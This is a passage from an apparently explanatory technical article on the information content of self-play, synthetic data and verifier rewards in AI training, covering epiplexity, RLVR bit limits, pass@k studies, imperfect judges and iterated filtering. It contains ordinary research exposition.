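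Second, some learners learn more than others from the same games. The researchers trained four networks on one fixed set of self-play games. A newer type of network raised the program's playing strength by over 600 Elo points (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). Using one network to both choose moves and evaluate positions, instead of two separate networks, added about another 600.

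Training stored only part of the computation in the network. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, so 2,130 points still depended on new computation at every move. The network alone was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and had a rating of 3,144.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The human games contained more information about how people play, which is different from information about how to win.

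### Information for a learner with limited computation

Ordinary information theory assigns almost no information to what AlphaGo Zero learned, since it all follows from the rules. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that depends on the learner's computing power. Take all programs that run within a time limit $T$ and assign probabilities to data $X$. Let $P^*$ be the one that minimises

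$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average length of the data when the program encodes them. The epiplexity $S_T(X)$ is the length of $P^*$, and the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$ is the second term at $P^*$. Epiplexity thus measures the structure that a learner can find in the available time, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

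Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a short program that assigns equal probabilities predicts them as well as any other. An alternating sequence of zeros and ones has almost no entropy or epiplexity. A set of chess games has some of both.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their rough estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays level, the estimate is a million bits. A more rigorous method, based on the divergence between a teacher network and a student network, usually gives an estimate several times smaller.

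Epiplexity is meant to reconcile the data-processing inequality with the success of synthetic data and self-play. The inequality limits how much information the data carry about the truth, but epiplexity can grow when a computer transforms the data. AlphaGo Zero's games could therefore add no information beyond what the rules imply and still contain a great deal for a network to learn.

The measure also agrees with the inequality about the simplest closed loop. Finzi and colleagues define a version of epiplexity relative to a model the learner already has. Samples from that model have almost none, because a short instruction to run the model predicts them as well as anything can. Voting, search and executing programs change the data, so the learner can still learn from it.

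The mathematical support is weaker than the general claim. The theorem about creating information concerns pseudorandom generators, which turn a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a 128-bit seed can produce a million bits that no feasible program can distinguish from coin tosses. But this increases time-bounded entropy, which is no use to a learner. The paper's only proof about epiplexity is that, for some data sets, it grows at least logarithmically with the size of the data.

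Experiments provide evidence that computation creates learnable structure. In one, a row of 64 cells, each on or off, changed over 48 steps according to a fixed rule, and a network had to predict the final row from the first. The network learned the pattern quickly under rule 15, but its loss never fell under rule 30. It kept improving slowly under rule 54, the only rule that produced much epiplexity. The three rules take about the same amount of computation, so processor hours alone do not determine how much there is to learn.

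In another experiment, networks learned from records of chess games that gave either the moves or the final position first. Both versions contain the same information in the ordinary sense. The records with the final position first had more epiplexity, and networks trained on them later became better at judging which side was ahead. The two groups did about equally well on chess puzzles.

Epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is true or useful. A multiplication table in which every product is wrong by a complicated rule could have more epiplexity than a correct one. A higher value can also reflect a lack of computing power. In another test with rule 54, networks with enough computation apparently learned the simple underlying rule, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues state that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any given task. The measure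 explains how a gain is possible without new information, but it does not predict how much a test score will improve.

### Learning from programs that the model invents

Researchers have begun to apply the measure to loops in which one model sets tasks and another solves them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that stronger task-setters produced data with more epiplexity in preliminary experiments. However, improving only the task-setter could reduce how much the solver was able to learn, so the two had to improve together.

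*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of learning without data. The researchers trained two networks from random parameters. A generator writes short programs, a simple computer runs them, and a learner trains to predict the output. The generator's reward is highest for programs whose output would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. The earlier idea of rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict was flawed because random bytes are hard to predict but teach the learner nothing.

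They then tested the learner on real text, images, speech, music and DNA. Its loss on these data fell predictably as the researchers used more computation, roughly as

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $E$ is the level at which the loss would settle, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Programs chosen at random from a fixed distribution brought much slower progress, so adapting the programs to the learner mattered.

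The loop was almost closed, since neither network trained on real data. But Cowsik and colleagues used the loss on real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. During the test, the learner also reads the earlier part of each real document before it predicts the next byte, so it can adapt to that document.

For most types of data, the exponent $\alpha$ was comparable to that of models trained on real data. The part of the loss above $E$ therefore shrinks at a similar relative rate, but the models don't necessarily predict equally well. A model can learn general patterns such as copying, nesting and repetition from programs, but not which city is the capital of a country, which no amount of computation would supply unless it appeared in the document.

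## Count the information in rewards and test results

An outside judge provides information that a closed loop cannot get, but each verdict adds very little. R1-Zero improved greatly on the AIME through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each attempt. At one bit each, the 5.3 million verdicts used in its training would fit into 0.7 megabytes. Researchers disagree about how much a model can improve from so little information.

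### What one verdict can carry

Let $V$ be a verdict of pass or fail on an attempt $A$, and let $X$ be whatever the learner is trying to find out. If the model's pass rate is $p$, then

$$I(X;V \mid A) \le H(V \mid A) \le H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The first inequality holds because a verdict cannot remove more uncertainty than there was about the verdict itself. The second holds because, on average, reading the attempt cannot make the verdict harder to predict. $H(p)$ is the binary entropy.

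The table compares this limit with the information from seeing the right answer, which is $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model had given that answer probability $p$. Both columns assume the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right.

| Pass rate | Most that a verdict can carry, in bits | Seeing the answer, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
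| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

At a pass rate of 1%, a success gives the full 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure gives only 0.014 bits. On average, the learner needs about 82 verdicts to get as much information as it would from seeing the answer once. A pass rate of 99% is no more informative than 1%, because the learner can again predict nearly every verdict.

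Errors by the judge lower the limit further. At a pass rate of 50%, a judge that is wrong 10% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits, as calculated earlier. At a pass rate of 1%, the same judge provides only 0.025 bits, less than a third of what a perfect one would.

For the weekly loop, a million perfect verdicts at a pass rate of 30% carry at most 881,000 bits, or 110 kilobytes. The amount can be much lower at the same average pass rate. If the model always solves the same 30% of the questions and never solves the rest, and this pattern is already known, the verdicts carry no information.

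### Making verdicts harder to predict

A developer can get more information from rewards by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time. R1-Zero could learn from a question only if some of its 16 attempts passed and some failed. This almost always happens at a pass rate of 50%, but at a pass rate of 1%, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time.

Problems that start at the right difficulty can become too easy as the model trains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with eight attempts per problem. Over 20 passes through the training set, the share of problems on which at least seven attempts succeeded rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the verdicts became easy to predict. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for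 LLMs* (2026) reports that, for the same number of attempts, problems of medium difficulty gave the best average result in all three model settings tested.

Measuring a problem's difficulty also requires attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used up to 768 attempts at a problem to determine how hard it was for the current model.

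In a two-player game, an equal opponent keeps the learner's pass rate near 50% without any need to measure it. If draws are impossible, the result of a game between equals carries one bit of information. Against an opponent rated 400 Elo points lower, the result carries about 0.44 bits, and against one rated 800 points lower, about 0.08. A program that plays against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, always has an equal opponent.

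Partial scores can provide far more information than a single pass/fail verdict. Suppose a piece of code has a one-half chance of passing each of ten independent tests. It passes all ten on average once in 1,024 attempts, so a single verdict on the whole set carries 0.011 bits. The number of tests passed carries 2.7 bits, and the ten separate results carry 10 bits.

A learner may still fail to use the extra information. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a small personal experiment in which simple networks had to memorise one number out of $N$. The table shows how many training episodes they needed.

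| Possible numbers | Shown the answer | Told right or wrong | Scored by distance from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | over 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | over 10,000 |

Guessing at random would find the number after 10, 100 or 500 attempts on average, so the networks in the third column learned almost nothing from wrong guesses. Distance scores contain enough information to find the number in a few guesses, yet they gave the worst results. The experimenter thinks the networks settled on guesses that earned partial credit. The same experiment on language models failed to converge in 117 of 120 runs, so the result may not extend beyond toy networks.

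### Choosing the question

The learner can gain much more if it also chooses what to ask. Suppose it must find an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and a judge will tell it whether any number it picks is above the threshold. The learner asks about 0.5, then about the midpoint of the half that contains the threshold, and so on. Each answer gives the learner a full bit of information and halves the interval, so 20 answers locate the threshold to within one part in a million.

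With random numbers instead of chosen ones, the interval that still contains the threshold has an average width of about $2/n$ after $n$ answers. Narrowing the interval to one part in a million takes about two million answers. After the first thousand, the learner can already predict 99.8% of the answers.

If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, each chosen answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so the learner needs at least 38 of them, still far fewer than two million.

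Binary search works only if the judge can answer questions that rule out half of the remaining candidates. Specifying one of a lock's million possible combinations also takes 20 bits, but each failed attempt rules out only one combination, so finding the right one takes about 500,000 attempts on average. Most RLVR resembles the lock, because a checker that tests only the final answer doesn't identify which step went wrong. A proof checker that reports the first faulty line is more like the judge in the binary search.

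*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives a general account of data efficiency that covers the choice of questions, how the learner seeks information and what it retains. It notes that data efficiency often becomes the limiting factor in real environments, whereas a simulator can supply more data for more computation. Standard language-model training leaves much of the choice of questions unused, because the developer picks the problems and the model samples its attempts at random from its own distribution instead of designing them to split the remaining possibilities in half.

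### Information per unit of computation

A verdict also takes much more computation than a token of pretraining text. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from than pretraining does for the same computation.

He starts by calculating how much information the text provides. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and also using the preceding text lowers it to perhaps 3. So for most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits.

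In reinforcement learning, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it receives a verdict. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical length for the mathematical reasoning models of the time, so the verdict provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. For longer tasks he uses tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. OpenAI's o3 solved half of the tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens per task, so a verdict would provide a millionth of a bit per token.

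Ord stresses that these are upper limits, and the limit for pretraining is probably much looser. Most of the 3 bits is noise, as with the coin flips, and the model can learn only from the excess log-loss. If the excess were 0.01 bits per token, pretraining's advantage over million-token tasks would shrink from a factor of about 3 million to 10,000.

Ord checks his figure against GPT-4, which he estimates has about a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, that is 3 bits of storage per token. But Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could store only 0.2 bits per token. The gap between the two kinds of training would still be very large, but Ord's check does not confirm its size.

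Ord's figure of one bit per verdict applies only at a pass rate of 50%, and the gap is wider at any other rate. At a pass rate of 1%, a 10,000-token attempt provides 0.000008 bits per token. Low pass rates could also last for most of the training. If every tenfold increase in the pass rate took a similar amount of computation, a model starting at one in 100,000 would spend four-fifths of its training below 10%, where a verdict carries less than half a bit. The early increases would probably be the slowest, since nearly every attempt fails and the rare successes change the parameters erratically. This is a strong reason to pretrain first and use rewards only once the model succeeds fairly often.

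Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning has worked so well because it greatly improves models at the tasks developers chose to reward, though not across the thousands of subjects that pretraining text covers without anyone having them in mind. He points out that DeepMind's game-playing programs became superhuman at one game but transferred little to others. If he is right, a high score on a rewarded task is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it was when pretraining produced the gains.

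### How much the model has to store

John Schulman, who wrote *LoRA Without Regret*, derives the limit of about one bit per attempt from the data-processing inequality. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, an attempt changes the parameters by

$$G = S \cdot \mathrm{Adv}$$

Here $S$ is the direction that makes the attempt more likely, and the advantage $\mathrm{Adv}$ is the weight that the attempt gets from its reward. The direction depends on the model and the attempt, but not on the unknown rule $R$ that assigns rewards. All new information about $R$ must therefore come through the advantage:

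$$I(G;R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv})$$

If the advantage takes one of $B$ values, the learner gets at most $\log_2 B$ bits from it per attempt, however large the model. If every attempt fails, the learner gets zero bits. This limit might not apply to other methods. For example, a learner that also trains to predict what its environment will do next could learn much more from each attempt.

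Schulman tested a consequence of this argument with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. In the smallest version, rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. This leaves about 3 million trainable parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion. The experiment used about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 32 attempts each, for at most 320,000 bits. Even the rank-1 version learned as well as full training. Qwen3-8B gave the same result on a larger and harder set of problems. In supervised training on large data sets, by contrast, the smaller adapters fell behind, as they should if they had run out of space.

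This agrees with the limit but does not test it closely. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter could store 6 million bits, 19 times more than the verdicts could supply.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues at Meta, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). They trained a short list of numbers and used fixed random matrices to spread them across the whole network. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K school mathematics test from 76% to 91%, while supervised training reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

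The run produced about 90,000 verdicts, but the trained model differs from the original by only 208 bits, enough to specify 13 tokens. So the model cannot have learned much new mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the original model already contained the knowledge and training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

The headline gain may be too large. Another table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2% on GSM8K, which would leave a gain of about 4 points. The harder tests are better evidence. After training on MATH problems, the average over six benchmarks was:

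| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

For the first model, which had already learned to follow instructions, training 13 parameters gave two thirds of the gain from full training. For the mathematics model, training 196 parameters gave less than a third of the gain. The required change can therefore be tiny, but its size depends on the starting model.

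The result also depends on the model family. With 100 trained parameters, a small Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K, while a Llama model of similar size averaged 60%. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

### Why a few bits can be enough

A bit count does not measure how useful the bits are. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every word, including many that have nothing to do with solving a problem. A verdict records only whether the attempt succeeded, and the developer wants to raise the success rate. A small amount of this information can therefore have a large effect on a model that already has most of the necessary skills.

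Suppose a model has 1,024 ways of approaching mathematics problems and uses each equally often, but only one works. Identifying that one takes 10 bits. A learner that tried them in turn would find it after about 512 attempts on average, which is as many as R1-Zero made in a single training step. Using only that approach would then raise the pass rate from 0.1% to 100%.

Suppose the model lacks 10,000 unrelated facts and has 1,000 equally likely guesses for each. Learning them all takes about 100,000 bits. If the model is told only whether each guess is right or wrong, it would need about 500 attempts per fact, or 5 million in total, nearly as many as in R1-Zero's entire run. If it read the facts in a text, it would need 10,000 examples.

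The two cases differ in whether one change helps with many questions. The number of verdicts limits how much separate information the model can acquire, but one useful habit can improve thousands of answers. Ord's estimate is therefore compatible with rapid gains on mathematics and code. The limit also supports his expectation about breadth, because verdicts on mathematics give no direct information about unrelated tasks.

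Morris and colleagues make a similar argument to explain the advantage of reinforcement learning in their experiment. Over many attempts, features of a solution that affect the reward add up, while the rest cancel out. Supervised training has to imitate the whole text because nothing marks the parts that matter. But the two models differed in their data as well as their training method. The supervised model learned from solutions it had not written, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would have separated the effect of the reward from the effect of familiar text.

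### Does the training add abilities or bring them out?

If a few bits can only select among skills a model already has, gains from RLVR should stop at the limit of those skills. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.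 On AIME 2024, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

A model can guess the final answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. The same pattern appeared in code, where guessing almost never works.

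Their evidence that the trained model's solutions were already available to the base model is weaker. They report that the base model gives these solutions a high probability per token, but they tested only two problems, and a high probability per token does not make a long solution likely. At a perplexity of 1.2, a particular 1,000-token solution has a probability of about one in $10^{79}$.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and confirmed by hand that its judgments were reliable. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem, $k$, up to 1,024.

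They also prove that rewarding right answers favours correct reasoning, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions reason correctly, and those solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 30% of the time. The average weight is then +0.97 for solutions with correct reasoning and −0.24 for the rest. Knowing whether an answer is right gives only 0.18 bits of information about whether the reasoning is correct, but the reward still favours correct reasoning on average. This explains how RLVR makes good reasoning more common, but it does not show that the reasoning is new, because the theorem concerns solutions that the model already produces.

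Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that pass@256 falls as a side effect of training too long on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem cannot raise pass@256, but still makes the model's output less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through their training set, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

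When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is the best evidence that verdicts alone can expand the set of problems a model can solve. They also found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, although more problems went from solvable to unsolved. The newly solved problems need to be compared with a control, because a problem with a pass rate of one in 500 fails 256 times in a row 60% of the time. Sampling the base model again would probably have solved some of them.

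A teacher's solutions can help a model solve more problems than RLVR alone. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary RLVR with a version that first gave the model a few worked solutions from a teacher, for problems near or beyond the model's limit. Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions expanded what a model could solve. Both results are consistent with the bit count, because a worked solution of thousands of tokens can carry far more information than a verdict.

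Studies of the networks' internals disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end, and interprets them as new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A feature too weak to detect at first may also have existed before training.

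How much RLVR helps depends on the starting model. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters failed at formal causal reasoning both before and after RLVR. For models with 7 billion or more, RLVR generalised better than supervised training on two of the three question types.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) blurs the line between old and new abilities by suggesting that a model can solve problems that were out of reach in practice without learning any new kind of step, if it becomes more reliable at the steps it already knows. If a solution needs $m$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $q$, the whole solution succeeds with probability $q^m$. Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% therefore raises the success rate of a 50-step solution from about 1 in 70,000 to 7.7%.

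A loop with a verifier can use this to make progress without a teacher. At the original pass rate, a verdict on the 50-step problem carries about 0.00025 bits. If the model first trains on shorter problems that use the same steps, and reaches 95% accuracy on each step, a verdict on the long problem carries 0.39 bits. The gain depends on the steps transferring from short problems to long ones, and on errors staying independent as solutions get longer.

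## Allow for a judge that makes mistakes

Most of the calculations about verdicts so far assumed that the judge is always right. Real judges let some wrong answers into the training set and throw out some right ones. The damage depends on both the judge and the model's pass rate.

### What a filter lets through

Suppose a model has pass rate $p$, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. If $p'$ is the share of accepted answers that are right, then

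$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine. For a model with a pass rate of 30%, the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, so 79% of the accepted answers are right. For a pass rate of 1%, they rise from 1:99 to 9:99, and only 8% of the accepted answers are right.

| Pass rate | Right after filtering, judge accepts 10% of wrong answers | Right after filtering, judge accepts 1% of wrong answers |
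|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 30% | 79% | 97% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% |

An average pass rate can hide the problem. If the model is right 59% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 1% on the hard half, its average is still 30%, and 79% of the accepted answers are still right. But on the hard half, 92% of the accepted answers are wrong. A model that learned to reproduce the accepted answers to each question would be right 93% of the time on the easy half and 8% on the hard half, an average of 51%.

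Checking the judge takes labelled data too. To turn a pass rate of 1% into a training set in which 79% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers can accept only about one in 424 wrong answers. To show with 95% confidence that the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than that, someone would have to collect about 1,270 of the model's wrong answers and find that the judge rejects them all. The result would apply only to the mistakes the model makes before training, because the trained model makes different ones.

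### Why repeated filtering stalls

If the judge made fresh, independent mistakes in every round, repeated filtering would greatly improve the model. If each generation reproduced the accepted answers of the one before, the odds of a right answer would grow ninefold per round, and a pass rate of 1% would reach 98.5% in four rounds. Even a judge that accepted 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones would take a model from 30% to 80% in 11 rounds.

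Most judges repeat their mistakes. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the first round removes every wrong answer it can detect. The next generation produces only answers that the judge accepts, of which 79% are right, so a second round changes nothing. The same judge that accepted 10% of wrong answers in the first round now accepts all of them.

A mixture of repeated and random mistakes can be worse. Suppose the judge always accepts one wrong answer in 20, perhaps because it contains a convincing fallacy, and accepts the other wrong answers about 5% of the time at random. Overall it still accepts 10% of the original wrong answers, and it accepts each right answer 90% of the time. The pass rate rises from 30% to 79% in the first round and 87% in the second, then falls to 75% after ten rounds, 51% after 20 and below 30% by the 29th. This happens because the convincing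 wrong answers pass every time and the right ones only nine times in ten, so the wrong ones make up a growing share. A developer could keep most of the gain by stopping after the second round, but would need an independent test to know when to stop.

### The gap between generating and verifying

The improvement that filtering makes possible is easy to measure before training. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the generation-verification gap and defines it as the average score of the model's answers after the judge has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average score before. In the example above, the gap is 49 percentage points at a pass rate of 30% and 7 points at 1%. If the trained model's average score is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the filtered answers, one round of training raises the average score by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

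The rise in score after training is a less reliable measure, because training can help for other reasons. Two of the models that Song and colleagues trained scored higher than the filtered answers they had learned from, because they had learned to put their answers in the format the test required.

To measure the gap, the researchers drew 128 answers to each question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models and had the models judge them. With nearly all methods, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers on GSM8K and the MATH competition problems. However, in another table, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters has a gap of 3.4 points with one method. When models reasoned before scoring, the gap as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with pretraining compute.

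The gap also depends on the task, as these results for Qwen-2 models show. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: accuracy | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Trivia: largest gap | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Small sudokus: accuracy | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Small sudokus: gap | 0.04 | −0.07 | 17.0 |

Recognising the right answer to a trivia question requires the same knowledge as producing it, so a model gains almost nothing by judging its own answers. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, at least in theory, but only the largest models could take advantage of this. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models had seen mathematical checking in pretraining but not sudoku checking. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

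They also paired different models as generator and judge. With the other model held fixed, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it. A loop with a fixed judge should therefore slow down as the model improves, because the remaining mistakes are harder to detect.

Repeated self-training slowed even though the judge changed along with the model. For four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The models also became less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues think the models failed to recognise their rare right answers and settled on wrong ones, much as in the filtering example.

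Combining judges can help if they make different mistakes. Requiring approval from two independent 90/10 judges would multiply the odds by 81 instead of nine. The measured benefit was much smaller. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the best single judging method gave a gap of 2.5 points, and requiring three methods to agree gave 3.7.

### The variance inequality

In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdicts change the parameters in many small, noisy steps, so a different calculation applies. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) derives the "variance inequality", a condition for a step to raise the true score on average.

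Let $F(\theta)$ be the true score of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $g$ be its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The loop cannot compute $g$. It computes an update from the model's attempts and the judge's scores:

$$u = \rho\, g + \xi_G + \xi_V$$

Here $\rho$ measures how well the judge's scores agree with the true ones, $\xi_G$ is noise from the random choice of attempts, and $\xi_V$ is noise from the judge's errors. A step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta u$ to the parameters. If the curvature of $F$ never exceeds $L$, Taylor's theorem gives

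$$F(\theta + \eta u) - F(\theta) \ge \eta\, g\cdot u - \frac{\eta^2 L}{2}\|u\|^2$$

The noise terms average zero, so $g \cdot u$ averages $\rho\|g\|^2$. They do not vanish from the squared length of the update, which averages $\rho^2\|g\|^2 + \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_V^2$, where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_V^2$ are the variances of the two kinds of noise. The expected gain is therefore positive if

$$\rho\,\|g\|^2 > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2\|g\|^2 + \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_V^2\right)$$

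With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta L = 0.1$, the total noise variance must be less than 9.75 times $\|g\|^2$. Halving the step size raises the limit to 19.75 times. As long as $\rho$ is positive, some step size always satisfies the condition, so under these assumptions noise makes learning slower but does not make it impossible. At the best step size, the gain that the inequality guarantees is a fraction

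$$\frac{\rho^2\|g\|^2}{\rho^2\|g\|^2 + \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_V^2}$$

of what it would guarantee without noise. In the example, with noise at 9.75 times $\|g\|^2$, this is 2.5%. If half of the noise came from the judge, a judge without noise would raise it to 4.9%. Chojecki advises developers to strengthen the verifier and not the generator, but the inequality treats the two kinds of noise alike, as the paper acknowledges. The advice rests on the practical point that a judge's noise is usually easier to reduce.

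The derivation assumes a smooth score, a small step, and two noise sources that average zero and are uncorrelated with the gradient and with each other. It also assumes the judge has no appreciable systematic bias, which is the most doubtful assumption for a long loop. A bias $b$ in the update adds $g \cdot b$ to the first term, and if $b$ points strongly enough against the gradient, the expected gain is negative at every step size. As the model approaches its best score, the gradient shrinks but the bias may not, so a bias that was harmless early can later stop or reverse progress.

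Chojecki also uses the inequality to explain why models that judge their own attempts often fail to improve, arguing that the generator and the judge are then equally noisy. This is plausible, but the inequality does not establish it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates it may still improve, and a smaller step would satisfy it anyway. The assumption of uncorrelated noise is also least credible when a model judges its own attempts.

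### When weak help is enough

A loop can tolerate a very poor source of outside answers if it can reliably identify the good ones. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a loop over a fixed set of questions. In each round, the model makes $k$ attempts at every question, and a perfect check keeps a right answer if there is one. The remaining questions go to an outside source that answers at least a fraction $\beta$ of them correctly but doesn't indicate which answers are correct. The next model trains on everything collected so far, with a fixed total weight $\alpha$ on each round's outside answers.

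For $|P|$ questions, the final model's error is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - 1/T$, if the number of rounds $T$ and the number of attempts $k$ satisfy

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta} + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon} + 1, \qquad k \ge \frac{2\ln T + \ln|P|}{\beta}$$

With 10,000 questions, a target error of 5%, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a source that is right 10% of the time, 58 rounds of 174 attempts per question are enough. If the source is right only 1% of the time, it takes 570 rounds of about 2,200 attempts, or roughly 120 times as many attempts in all.

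The proof resembles boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Each round, the outside source supplies a right answer to at least a fraction $\beta$ of the unsolved questions, so at $\beta = 0.1$, fewer than 10% remain unsolved after 22 rounds. Once a right answer is in the training set, the next model gives it often enough for the check to find it again, and further copies then outweigh the old wrong answers.

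The theorem assumes a weak source of answers but perfect selection, so it does not show that a weak judge is enough. It also requires the source to reach the fraction $\beta$ on any set of questions, including whichever ones are left over, so a question that the source can never answer breaks this assumption. The result concerns the questions in the training set, which the model could memorise.

### How a biased reference removes variety

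Some judges compare each output with a sample of real data instead of applying a fixed standard. For example, a hospital might keep the synthetic patient records that look most like its real ones. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a filter can cause the collapse it is meant to prevent, even when every generation also trains on all earlier data.

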